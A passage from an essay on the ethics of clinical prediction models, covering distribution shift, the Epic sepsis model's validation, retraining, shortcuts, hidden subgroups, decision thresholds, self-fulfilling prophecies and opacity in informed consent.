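The test is equally good in both clinics, but a patient who would agree to a biopsy at a 69% risk might reasonably refuse one at 16%. If she attends the second clinic and her doctor quotes the figure from the first, she makes her decision based on false information.

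A positive result multiplies the odds of disease by 0.9/0.1, or 9. The odds go from 1:4 to 9:4 in the first clinic and from 1:49 to 9:49 in the second. Dividing all the odds from a model that learned its risks in the first clinic by 12.25, the ratio between the two starting odds, therefore gives the right odds for the second. The Kawasaki researchers made this kind of correction, called intercept-only recalibration, without retraining the rest of the model.

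This works only if nothing but prevalence has changed. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) points out that a change in the images can alter a model's outputs much as a change in prevalence does. Suppose the second clinic, which normally sees 116 flags per 1,000 patients, suddenly sees 260. The disease may have spread to 20% of patients, so that 180 of those flagged are ill, or a new scanner may have raised the number of false alarms from 98 to 242, so that only 18 are. If the clinic recalibrated for a higher prevalence when the scanner was the real cause, it would quote a risk of 69% to patients whose real risk was 7%. The clinic can't tell which change has happened by counting flags, so somebody has to find out which patients are ill or examine how the images have changed.

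### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. More than half of American hospitals use records software from Epic Systems. In 2018 the company released a model that warned staff about patients at risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic had built the model on data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

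In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of them, and the model missed 1,709 of these cases even though it gave alerts in 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total. Patient Safety Solutions lists its sensitivity as 33%, its specificity as 83% and its positive predictive value as 12%. The AUROC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. Most of the septic patients the model identified were already getting timely antibiotics. It flagged only 183 septic patients whose doctors had not treated them promptly, or about one for every 38 stays with an alert.

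At least two causes besides distribution shift contributed to the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's. Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes. University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes a Michigan researcher who said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different and less clinically meaningful definition. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so part of the score reflected that suspicion.

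The variation between hospitals is better evidence of shift, because the model is the same at each one. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies and found an average AUROC of 0.65, with very large differences between sites. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. When COVID-19 gave many patients fevers without bacterial sepsis, the model at Michigan began to raise spurious alerts, and the hospital switched it off in April 2020.

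Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems, all of which had tuned it. The new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one at the same sites. When the researchers set each version's threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13 to 26% of the new version's alerts were correct, compared with 7 to 14% of the old version's.

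This is a clear but incomplete improvement. Staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis within the next 12 hours. The score threshold needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan but 37 at Emory in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get very different results. The study also did not measure the model's effect on deaths. Epic said that 731 hospitals were using the new version in August 2025, and that more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

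### Detecting shift and retraining

A hospital that waits for confirmed outcomes may learn of a fault months late. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, tried to detect shift without waiting for outcomes, using records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. They trained a model to predict death within two weeks and kept a sample of its outputs for reference. They then compared this sample with the model's outputs for patients from the latest 14 days. If chance alone would produce so large a difference less than 1% of the time, the system updated the model.

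Perhaps unexpectedly, the method detected no shift when two hospitals upgraded their troponin test, which helps to diagnose heart attacks, but did detect one when another hospital changed how often it ordered two other blood tests. Updating the model after a detected shift worked better than updating on a fixed schedule. The paper also reports an AUROC gain of 0.44 over an unchanged model during the pandemic. A smaller gain would be more credible, but one this large is hard to believe. AUROC runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect ranking, so the unchanged model would have had to be close to guessing.

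An output check of this kind cannot show whether patients are getting worse predictions. Outputs may change because the ward has sicker patients, whom the model still scores correctly, or they may stay the same while the disease changes. The check can therefore give a reason to examine patient outcomes, but it does not replace examining them.

The case for retraining is strongest where conditions change quickly. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, simulated five years of use on 409,307 visits to a children's hospital in Perth. The model estimated how many beds the hospital would need each day. Without retraining, its average error grew from 2.7 beds a day in 2019 to 10.6 in 2024, but with weekly retraining it fell to 1.8. Monthly retraining did about as well as weekly over the whole period,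 and one round took about five minutes on the hospital's computers. The unchanged model's AUROC, which measures how well it ranked patients, fell much less, from 0.85 to 0.80, so a hospital that monitored only this measure could have overlooked much of the problem.

Other models hardly decay. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* examined a Polish intensive care registry from 2010 to 2020 and found that many risk factors had become stronger or weaker predictors of death. These changes partly cancelled out, so the model still ranked patients well and needed only a new baseline risk. *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* also disputes that decay is inevitable, and adds that a thorough refit can make a model worse when the new data contain few events. Researchers also disagree about which data to use for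 retraining. In Toronto, data from the previous 60 days gave the best results, but a study reviewed in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) found it safer to retrain on the full history.

Retraining can also help patients on average but leave some worse off. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, followed models that predicted complications in 1.7 million operations on American veterans over 11 years. They updated the models whenever overall calibration worsened. Where gaps had developed between Black and White patients, or between women and men, the updates closed some and widened others.

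*Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (2026) describes how adding a blood test result to a hospital's model can harm some untested patients if doctors order the test only for patients they are worried about. In simulations on 78,475 emergency visits, an update that improved prediction moved patients without the new data down the alert list. This may be right for most of them, since their doctors saw no cause for concern. But a patient whose doctor overlooked the disease misses the test and can then also be moved down the list. The re-ranking did not appear with gradient-boosted trees, the type of model that Epic's second version uses.

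### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but has no stable connection with the disease. Ink around a suspicious mole is one example. Finlayson and colleagues cite a test of a commercial melanoma detector on the same moles before and after someone marked them with a surgical pen. The detector's specificity, the share of harmless moles that it cleared, differed by up to 40 percentage points depending on the marking. The same detector would therefore perform differently for a dermatologist who marks moles and a family doctor who does not.

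Medical images also contain information about a hospital's equipment and procedures. A hip fracture model trained only on X-rays came to depend heavily on the make of scanner and the date of the doctor's order. Its performance dropped significantly when researchers compared patients who were alike in these respects. This happens because hospitals send different patients to different machines. For example, they use portable scanners mostly for people too ill to leave their beds.

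A hypothetical example shows how misleading a shortcut can be. Hospital A has 1,000 chest X-rays, 300 of them with pneumonia, and hospital B has 1,000, 10 of them with pneumonia. A model learns to recognise the hospital, perhaps from a label in the corner of the image, and flags every scan from A and none from B. It catches 300 of 310 pneumonia cases (97%) and correctly clears 990 of 1,690 scans without pneumonia (59%). Its AUROC on the pooled data is 0.78, which some developers would consider promising. Within either hospital it is 0.50, no better than chance, because the model has not learned to detect signs of pneumonia.

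Models can also use race as a shortcut. Radiologists can barely tell a patient's race from a scan, but Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) found in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* that models could, with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays. Body mass index alone gave an AUROC of only 0.55, so differences in build do not explain the result. An image model can therefore infer race even when it is deleted from the patient's record. The model could then learn that a disease is rarer in one group and lower that group's scores, regardless of what the individual scans show.

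A model can contain information about a patient's race that does not affect its diagnoses. In the comparison of 117 chest X-ray models, some of the apparent race gaps turned out to be differences between hospitals. To show that race is a shortcut, a researcher has to show that the model's predictions depend on it.

A shortcut is a fault in what the model learned, whereas distribution shift is a change in the model's surroundings. A shortcut may exist for years before a shift exposes it. The pen marks, for example, do no visible damage until the model is used on patients whose doctor does not draw them. A shortcut also differs from the biased data of the cost algorithm, where the label was wrong and would have stayed wrong however well the model learned it. A model can learn to rely on pen marks even if every label in a melanoma dataset is correct.

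### Hidden subgroups

A hidden subgroup is a set of cases on which a model performs poorly even though its average score is good. In *Hidden stratification causes clinically meaningful failures in machine learning for medical imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) tested a model for detecting collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube called a chest drain, and many patients in the dataset already had one. The model's AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without one.

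The model performs worst on patients without chest drains, who are the ones who need it, because doctors have already diagnosed and treated the patients with drains. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 800 of 1,000 patients with collapsed lungs have drains. If the model detects 95% of these cases (760) and 60% of the other 200 (120), its overall sensitivity is 88%. A hospital that buys it to catch missed cases would get a sensitivity of 60%.

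In this example the hidden subgroup results from a shortcut, but the two can occur separately. A model may do badly on a rare type of tumour simply because its training data contained few examples. The failure doesn't require a distribution shift either, as it can be found in the original test data if they are divided into the right subgroups. It is hard to know which subgroups to check. Hospitals record sex and age, so an analyst can easily check whether a model performs badly for women or older patients. But almost no dataset records whether each patient has a chest drain, so somebody must first suspect that it matters and then look through the images.

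### Who bears an unmeasured risk

Wong and colleagues say that health systems commonly adopt sepsis tools without testing them on their own patients, so nobody at such a hospital can say how often the software is wrong there. Patients can fairly complain about this when the hospital could easily have found out. A lack of local evidence is not always objectionable, since doctors also prescribe drugs to patients quite unlike those in the trials, and medicine could not function if they needed local evidence for everything. But local testing is usually much easier for software than for drugs. A hospital can run the model silently, storing its predictions without showing them to staff, and later compare them with what happened. The Massachusetts hospitals in Dutta and colleagues' study did this for more than five months before deciding whether to use the second version of Epic's sepsis model.

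Hospitals that differ from the training sites seem to bear more of the risk, and training sites are not typical. *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (Owens, Griffen and Damaraju, 2025) cites a review of diagnostic algorithms in which 71% used data from California, Massachusetts or New York, and 34 American states contributed no data. One interviewee in the paper doubted that anyone would notice if a model broke in a community clinic in southern Idaho.

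Distribution shift can also disadvantage patients at academic hospitals, not only poor or rural patients. In Toronto, models trained at academic hospitals worked in community hospitals, but models trained at community hospitals did not work as well in academic ones. The second version of Epic's sepsis model had its highest AUROC at a safety-net hospital in Cleveland and its lowest at Michigan's academic centre, where sepsis often begins later in the stay and is harder to predict. All four sites had tuned the model locally, so these results don't show how well it would perform at a new site without tuning. Small hospitals may be at a more general disadvantage because they have fewer patients to test a model on and fewer people able to test it, so an equally large fault would last longer there.

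Distribution shift can also undermine consent. Davis and colleagues based their models on a risk calculator from the American College of Surgeons, which surgeons use when they discuss an operation with a patient. Among the veterans in their study, the share who returned to hospital within 30 days of surgery fell from 9.3% in 2013 to 7.3% in 2023. If its inputs did not reflect that decline, a model from 2013 would overstate the average patient's risk by about a quarter in 2023. Even if a surgeon quoted the figure in good faith, her patient would be deciding on outdated evidence, and in a close case might have decided differently with an accurate figure. The hospital owes its patients a recently checked figure, at least when the check is easy.

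### Right for the wrong reason

Suppose the melanoma software flags a woman's mole because of the ink around it. The mole is cancerous, a surgeon removes it and she recovers. Has anyone wronged her, even though she has suffered no harm?

A useful diagnostic cue has a connection with the disease that will still be there for the next patient. Doctors can rely on such a cue without being able to explain it, and nobody complains if it works. Ink on a mole has no such connection. It was there because a doctor already found the mole suspicious, so the software only gave her own opinion back to her. If she took this as independent confirmation, she was more confident than the evidence allowed. This did no damage here, but with a harmless mole, the same false confirmation could lead to needless surgery.

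Adding a second patient tests the case better. Suppose a man attends the same clinic with a melanoma that has no ink on it, the software clears it, and the cancer spreads. Suppose also that the hospital knew about the fault and ignored it. Most people would agree that the hospital wronged him. Yet it treated the woman the same way, since it also relied on software it knew to be unreliable for her diagnosis. The two cases differed only in the pen mark on her skin. If the wrong lies in what the hospital did rather than in the outcome, the hospital wronged both patients.

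Some philosophers would disagree, because they doubt that exposing someone to a risk wrongs that person if the harm never occurs. Courts also generally require an injury before awarding damages. On that view, the hospital behaved badly, but the woman has no complaint of her own. This seems too weak, because if she found out, she could reasonably demand an explanation and an assurance that her next scan would be safer, which a stranger who read about the case could not do on his own behalf.

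As with the missed wrist fracture, whether the hospital wronged either patient depends on what it knew or should have known. If careful testing had failed to reveal the shortcut, the hospital wronged neither. Being right for the wrong reason is therefore evidence of a fault rather than a wrong in itself, and a hospital that discovers it has a duty to act before the next patient arrives.

### Who should monitor, and the comparison with doctors

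Finlayson and colleagues divide the work of monitoring models between a hospital committee, which tracks accuracy and reviews changes in equipment, and front-line clinicians, who report predictions that clash with their own judgement. In practice, often nobody is responsible for this work. Owens and colleagues interviewed 21 clinicians, computer scientists, lawyers and other specialists. Nearly all discussed models losing accuracy, but none described a well-funded, structured plan for maintenance. One recalled a laboratory computer system that produced wrong results for six months before a researcher noticed by chance. Owens and colleagues suspect that some of this ignorance is convenient for institutions, since the law does not always hold them liable for harms they say they did not know about.

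If responsibility depends on control and foresight, the hospital has the main duty to monitor the model. It chooses the software, knows when it has bought a new scanner and holds the records of what happened to its patients. The developer also has a duty, because only it knows what went into the model and it may hear of the same fault from many customers. An individual doctor can report an odd result but sees too few cases to measure an error rate. A small hospital that cannot monitor a model itself still has the duty. It can pay someone else to do the work, share it with other hospitals or decline to use the model.

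Shared monitoring is feasible but still at an early stage. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) tested a system at two NHS trusts that keeps scans inside each hospital and sends out only summary figures. The test simulated use on old X-rays, and some of the authors work for the company that makes the system. The system flagged some unusual images, mostly of poor quality, and showed that the outputs of two commercial products were largely stable. At one trust, the researchers could not analyse images or outputs because the system had kept its raw data for only 30 days and they went to collect it too late.

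Doctors' skills do not transfer perfectly to new settings either, and if hospitals accept this, it may seem unfair to demand more of software. A specialist who moves from a cancer centre to a village practice will at first suspect cancer too often, for the same reason that a model would. Finlayson and colleagues note that doctors struggled to interpret the results when laboratories introduced more sensitive troponin tests.

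The objection is right that a model should be compared with the doctors who would work without it. A model that has lost some accuracy may still be better than they are, and switching it off could then injure people. None of these studies measured whether doctors' judgement declines faster or slower than a model's accuracy when conditions change, so nobody can say in general which adapts better. A doctor can notice that a patient is unlike those she trained on and ask a colleague, while a model is easier to test on thousands of old cases, and the one in Perth took five minutes to retrain.

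The duty to monitor remains despite this objection. Hospitals supervise newly arrived doctors and review their results because skills may not transfer. Software also spreads its mistakes more widely, because hundreds of hospitals using the same untuned model can misjudge a new kind of patient in the same week, whereas a single doctor's colleagues may judge that patient differently.

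## Accurate predictions that harm patients

A model can predict the right quantity accurately and still make care worse. This can happen when the rule for turning predictions into decisions doesn't account for how much worse one kind of error is than another, or when the predictions change who gets treated. Ordinary accuracy scores don't detect either problem.

### From a probability to a decision

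Many diagnostic models produce a probability, such as a 10% chance that a mole is a melanoma. Somebody then has to choose a threshold above which doctors act, in this case by taking a biopsy. Let $p$ be the probability of melanoma, $F$ the cost of a false alarm (a needless biopsy) and $M$ the cost of a miss. "Cost" here includes pain, lost years of life and anything else that matters, not only money. A biopsy is a mistake only if the mole is harmless, so its expected cost is $(1-p)F$. Leaving the mole alone is a mistake only if it is a melanoma, so the expected cost of that is $pM$. The biopsy is the better choice when $(1-p)F < pM$, which rearranges to:

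$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

If a missed melanoma is 20 times as bad as a needless biopsy, the threshold for a biopsy is a 1/21, or about 5%, chance of melanoma. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, which also gives the highest accuracy because every error lowers accuracy by the same amount.

Suppose a clinic sees 1,000 moles. The model gives 50 of them a 60% risk of melanoma, 350 a 10% risk and 600 a 1% risk. These risks are correct, so 71 of the moles are melanomas.

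| | 50% threshold | 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Melanomas found | 30 | 65 |
| Melanomas missed | 41 | 6 |
| Needless biopsies | 20 | 335 |
| Accuracy | 93.9% | 65.9% |
| Total cost, if a miss equals 20 needless biopsies | 840 | 455 |

The lower threshold detects 35 more melanomas but leads to 315 more unnecessary biopsies, or nine for each additional melanoma. Anyone who would accept 20 unnecessary biopsies to detect one more melanoma would therefore prefer the lower threshold, even though it reduces accuracy by 28 percentage points.

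Doctors already allow for the consequences of a wrong diagnosis. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (Challen, Denny and colleagues, 2019) calls the failure to do so "insensitivity to impact". The paper discusses a well-known comparison of software with dermatologists, in which the dermatologists over-diagnosed malignancy to be on the safe side. This caution was sensible, but it lowered their apparent accuracy, which was how the comparison scored them.

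Researchers still rely heavily on measures that ignore the harm that errors cause. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 machine learning conferences. Accuracy was the most common measure at two of them, and AUROC at the third, which specialises in health. AUROC amounts to an average over many thresholds, weighted by the model's own scores, instead of a result at a single chosen threshold. The relative importance of misses and false alarms therefore depends on the model, not on how much each error harms patients.

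Net benefit accounts for the harm of each kind of error. It is the share of patients whose disease the model finds, minus $F/M$ times the share it falsely flags. In the mole example, the 5% threshold has a net benefit of 0.065 − 0.335/20, or about 0.048, which is equivalent to finding 48 melanomas per 1,000 moles with no needless biopsies. The 50% threshold scores 0.029, and biopsying every mole scores 0.025.

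Unlike AUROC, net benefit also depends on whether the predicted probabilities are right. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) imagine dividing every prediction from a prostate cancer model by ten. The patients' ranking would stay the same, and so would the AUROC, but a man with a 40% risk would hear that it was 4% and would probably decline a biopsy he needed.

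### Why the ratio is a value judgement

The ratio depends partly on facts. Vickers and his co-authors describe a drug that prevents 10% of heart attacks but causes a serious side effect, such as a stroke, in 1% of patients. If both events are equally bad, the drug is worth taking only above a 10% risk of heart attack, because at that risk it prevents heart attacks in 1% of patients. If it prevented 20% of heart attacks, the threshold would fall to 5%. A trial can measure how well the drug works, but not whether a stroke is as bad as a heart attack.

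Patients who understand the evidence correctly can still reasonably disagree about such comparisons. A man with young children may accept many needless biopsies to avoid one missed prostate cancer, while an older man who dislikes invasive procedures may accept few.

Whether a system is worth using can depend on how bad a missed disease is thought to be compared with a needless procedure. Marchetti, Cowen and colleagues (2023), in *Prospective validation of dermoscopy-based open-source artificial intelligence*, showed dermatologists an algorithm's scores for 603 suspicious skin lesions. The dermatologists biopsied every lesion, but also recorded what they would have done given the scores. They would have avoided 171 needless biopsies but would not have biopsied four of the 95 melanomas, although one of those four would have had short-term monitoring and another an adhesive skin-patch test.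 That is about 43 needless biopsies avoided for each melanoma not biopsied. Using the scores would therefore suit a patient who thinks a missed melanoma is as bad as 20 needless biopsies, but a patient who thinks it is as bad as 50 would be better off having every lesion biopsied. The researchers considered it plausible to set the threshold for biopsy anywhere from a 2% to a 20% risk of melanoma, which means that reasonable people might consider a missed melanoma as bad as anywhere from 49 needless biopsies down to 4.

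A developer who builds in one threshold and shows only "benign" or "suspicious" makes this judgement for every patient. Some default is unavoidable, because a screening programme cannot interview everyone and some patients have no settled preference. But the software could also show the probability, so that patients who have a preference can act on it.

### McDougall's argument about fixed values

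The same problem arises when software ranks treatments. In the late 2010s IBM sold Watson for Oncology, a system that gave doctors a ranked list of cancer treatments. The ethicist Rosalind McDougall criticised it in *Computer knows best* (2019).

1. Which treatment is best for a patient depends partly on what that patient values, such as a longer life or a more comfortable one.
2. The software ranks treatments by a fixed value, the length of survival.
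3. Nothing prompts the doctor or the patient to notice that the ranking depends on a value at all.
4. The ranking can therefore displace the patient's own values, and return medicine to a time when doctors decided what was good for people.

For example, suppose treatment A gives a patient 24 months of life, ten of them with severe nausea, and treatment B gives her 20 months without it. A ranks first by survival. But if she values a month with nausea at half a good month, A is worth 14 + 5 = 19 good months to her and B is worth 20. B is better for any patient who values a month with nausea at less than 0.6 of a good month.

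The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci replied to McDougall in *Should we be afraid of medical AI?* He objects that Watson used machine learning and should not be called AI, but her argument does not depend on what Watson is called. He also argues that machine learning is well suited to taking account of individual preferences, and definitely better suited than an overworked oncologist. McDougall agrees that software could take account of them. She calls for "value-flexible" systems that respond to each patient's goals, and in *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI* (2019) she replied that she had described opportunities as well as risks.

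His most important objection is that Watson only supplied evidence as advice, and the doctor and patient still made the decision. He adds that doctors have always presented options in some order, so the worry is not specific to software. McDougall replies to the first point that a patient's values should shape the ranking from the start, because discussing them only once the list is finished gives the patient a smaller role.

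Di Nucci is right that a ranking does not override anyone who feels free to ignore it. But his distinction between evidence and decisions partly undermines his argument, because "24 months, ten of them with nausea" is evidence, whereas "A is better than B" already includes a judgement about what matters. He also worries that mixing patients' preferences into the calculation would make the advice opaque and no longer purely medical. The threshold formula may avoid this by keeping the prediction separate from the preferences. The model provides $p$ and the patient provides the ratio of harms, so anyone can see which is which.

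*Watson, autonomy and value flexibility* (Debrabander and Mertes, 2021) proposes testing how often rankings displace patients' values by using value-congruence, a measure already used for patient decision aids. It compares the treatment a patient ends up with against what the patient says matters to them. McDougall has identified a real risk, but its size will be unknown until someone applies such a test. *Clinical AI needs visible value labels* describes a more recent proposal to test each clinical AI tool on a library of cases where the decision depends on values, and to publish the results as a label. The label could show a hospital, for instance, that a model's recommendations usually match what most insurers prefer when most patients prefer something else, but it could not show what any particular patient wants.

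### Predictions that come true because doctors act on them

A prediction can also harm patients by changing their treatment. Challen and colleagues warned of software that predicts a poor outcome for certain cancer patients, who then receive palliative instead of curative care and do badly, as predicted. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023; published in *Patterns* in 2025) shows mathematically when this happens.

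Their main example concerns radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, a hospital decides to reserve it for the patients likely to live longest. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate, and stops treating patients with fast-growing tumours, who have the worst outlook. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the patients radiotherapy would have helped no longer receive it, while the hospital continues to treat patients who don't benefit.

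In a hypothetical example, a hospital treats 200 patients, 100 with a marker of aggressive disease and 100 without. A model correctly predicts that patients with the marker are less likely to survive. The hospital then stops treating the patients with the marker.

| | Everyone treated | Marker group untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors with the marker | 40 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Survivors without the marker | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
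| Deaths | 80 | 110 |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.85 |

The AUROC (also called the AUC) is the share of survivor-and-death pairs that the model ranks correctly, with ties counting as half. At first, 120 survivors and 80 deaths make 9,600 pairs. In 80 × 60 = 4,800 of them, the survivor lacks the marker and the patient who died has it, so the model ranks them correctly. In another 4,000, both patients have the same score. The AUROC is therefore (4,800 + 2,000)/9,600, or 0.71. After the change, 30 more patients have died and there are 9,900 pairs, of which 7,200 are correct and 2,500 are tied. The model appears to have improved because its AUROC has risen to 0.85.

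The AUROC rises because the change widened the survival gap between the two groups, which makes survivors easier to tell from those who die. Van Amsterdam and his co-authors prove that the AUROC will stay the same or rise if a treatment helps both groups and a hospital that used to treat everyone or no one now treats only those with a good predicted outcome. Whether patients are better or worse off depends on who gained or lost a treatment that works. Neither result depends on how accurate the model was on past data.

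The proof covers a simple case, with one yes-or-no feature and a hospital that previously treated all patients alike. In the researchers' simulations, harmful cases arose without extreme treatment effects, and even when the treatment worked about equally well in both groups. The simulations make the danger plausible, but the paper does not document a hospital where it happened. The closest real-world example it cites is small cell lung cancer, where doctors use prognostic scores to avoid over-treating patients with a poor outlook, which is sensible if treatment is futile. The risk is greatest for groups that have received poor care, because an accurate model will predict poor outcomes for them and doctors may take this as a reason to offer them less.

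### Checking a model after deployment

A hospital that monitors only the AUROC can therefore draw the wrong conclusion in either direction. Van Amsterdam and his co-authors explain what a change in AUROC implies in the simple case.

| Who gets treatment under the model | Previous policy | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients expected to do well | Treat everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
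| Patients expected to do well | Treat no one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients at high risk | Treat everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients at high risk | Treat no one | Harmful | Beneficial |

The last row includes many ordinary preventive treatments. Suppose that, without treatment, 40 of 100 people whom a model rates as high-risk and 10 of 100 whom it rates as low-risk have heart attacks. A clinic then gives the high-risk group a drug that halves its heart attacks to 20. The model's AUROC falls from 0.70 to 0.60. If the clinic withdrew the model because of the lower AUROC and so stopped giving the drug, 20 more people would have heart attacks.

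Calibration, the match between predicted and actual risks, is more informative but still ambiguous. In the cancer example, the model predicted 40% survival for patients with the marker and only 10% survived, so a calibration check would detect a change. It would also detect a change in the heart attack example, where the model helped patients. Calibration that stays perfect is not reassuring either. The model's predictions matched survival under the old policy, so if they still match, survival has not changed in either group and the model has made no difference to outcomes. With more complicated models, calibration could also stay the same because gains and losses cancel out among patients who share a score.

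When a model loses calibration, hospitals commonly retrain it on recent data. This often helps when patients or equipment have changed, but here it would entrench the harm. The retrained model would predict 10% survival for patients with the marker, and it would be well calibrated, with an AUROC of 0.85. A doctor might then tell the next such patient that treatment is futile because only 10% survive, when that is the survival rate without treatment.

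Monitoring therefore has to track who receives treatment and what happens to them, separately for the groups whose care the model changes. Van Amsterdam and his colleagues found that guidance from American and European regulators focused on predictive performance instead. Comparing outcomes before and after a model is introduced is better than nothing, but other changes, such as a new drug or a different mix of patients, may also have affected the outcomes.

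### What trials can show

A retrospective test compares a model's predictions with what happened to past patients. In the cancer example, every past patient received treatment, so the records could not show that only 10% of those with the marker would survive without treatment. A larger dataset from the same hospital would also lack untreated patients.

Van Amsterdam and his co-authors recommend cluster-randomised trials, which give the model to some randomly chosen doctors or clinics and not to others, and then compare their patients' outcomes. In the example, 90 of every 200 patients would survive where doctors used the model, and 120 of every 200 where they did not. Researchers could see that the model was harming patients without knowing why.

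The result would apply to the model as those doctors used it. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data*, separate the steps between a prediction and an outcome. The doctor sees the recommendation and follows or modifies it, and the patient then does or does not receive the treatment. If doctors in the cancer example overruled the model for half the patients with the marker, chosen at random, there would be about 15 extra deaths instead of 30. The number would be different if they overruled it mainly for the patients treatment helps most. Ordinary hospital records often omit these steps, so when a treatment matches the recommendation, the doctor may still have chosen it independently or never have seen the recommendation.

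In *A normative framework for artificial intelligence as a sociotechnical system in healthcare*, McCradden, Joshi and colleagues (2023) compare a medical AI model to a drug, which may help, do nothing or kill depending on the dose, the schedule and the patient. They argue that researchers should test a model together with the practices that surround it. They also cite reviews in which two-fifths of the AI tools that had reached clinical trials did not do better than standard care. Those tools did not necessarily harm anyone, but the figure is a reason not to infer benefit from accuracy. Trials can also miss rare harms, and an average result can hide harm to a small group unless researchers report that group separately.

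### Is the treatment policy to blame?

One could object that the cancer model was not at fault. It predicted that patients with the marker were less likely to survive, and they were. The hospital made the mistake by assuming that patients with a poor outlook have little to gain from treatment. Suppose that 75 of the 100 patients without the marker would survive untreated. If the hospital had to save 100 treatment places, it could have used the same model to withhold treatment from the patients without the marker instead, and five more people would have died rather than thirty.

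This objection identifies the cause correctly. Pfohl and colleagues similarly argue that fairness depends on the effects of a policy that uses a model, not on the model itself. But if the same accurate model can lead to five extra deaths or thirty, a hospital cannot use its accuracy to predict which will happen, so accuracy is still not evidence of safety.

The objection also assumes that different people make the model and the policy. A developer who sells software with a built-in threshold, or markets a survival score as a way to choose who gets radiotherapy, has set part of the policy. That developer should have estimated survival both with and without treatment, since the choice depends on the difference. Van Amsterdam and his co-authors recommend models that do this, although such models require either trial data or strong assumptions about why past patients received their treatments.

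If responsibility depends on control and foresight, a developer who supplies only a probability, and states clearly that it describes patients under existing treatment, has done much less wrong than one who supplies a recommendation. In both cases, the hospital is still responsible for withdrawing a treatment without evidence that patients could do without it. It would need the same evidence if a committee of doctors had proposed the change, and an accurate survival forecast does not provide it.

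## Opaque models, informed consent and the ability to contest a decision

The hospital that withheld radiotherapy misused an accurate forecast, but it could see that the forecast depended on how fast a tumour grew. With many models, nobody can see what a prediction depends on. A model is opaque to people who cannot find out, or cannot understand, how it reached its output. Some ethicists hold that this opacity makes informed consent impossible. Others reply that doctors have always relied on treatments they cannot explain.

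### Kinds of opacity

Zhang and Zhang describe three causes of opacity. Companies keep some algorithms as trade secrets. Lay people, including most patients, lack the expertise to understand an algorithm even when it is public. And some models are so complex that their own designers cannot understand them. A regulator can make a company disclose a secret algorithm, and education can help a doctor read it. But disclosure and education do little to explain a deep neural network, which may use millions of learned weights to turn an image into a diagnosis. An engineer could inspect every weight and still be unable to explain why the model classified one mole as malignant and another as harmless.

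Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, follow the philosopher Anders Søgaard in dividing the problem of complexity into training opacity and inference opacity. Training opacity means experts cannot say how the data produced the model's weights, which can depend even on the order of the training examples. Inference opacity means they cannot say why a particular input leads to a particular output. A patient who asks why the software chose her treatment faces inference opacity, while training opacity is more of a problem for a hospital that wants to know how a fault arose.

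An opaque model may be nearly always right even though nobody understands it. Transparency doesn't guarantee reliability either, since a rule that diagnoses cancer in everyone over 50 is completely transparent and nearly always wrong.

A missing confidence estimate is a separate problem from opacity. Suppose an opaque model is right for 950 of 1,000 patients, but its accuracy is 99% for 900 of them (891 correct) and only 59% for the other 100 (59 correct). If the model reports a well-calibrated probability with each answer, a patient can find out which group she is in, even though nobody knows how the model works. *Trust, Trustworthiness, and the Future of Medical AI* (Goisauf, Cano Abadía and colleagues, 2025) argues that systems should report their uncertainty and indicate when they cannot give an accurate answer for a particular patient. Someone deciding whether to have surgery might find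 that more useful than an explanation of how the model works.

### The consent argument

*Ethics of AI in Medicine* credits Bjerring and Busch with the worry that doctors who do not understand a system's decision cannot explain it to the patient, who then cannot make an informed choice. Set out in full, the argument is:

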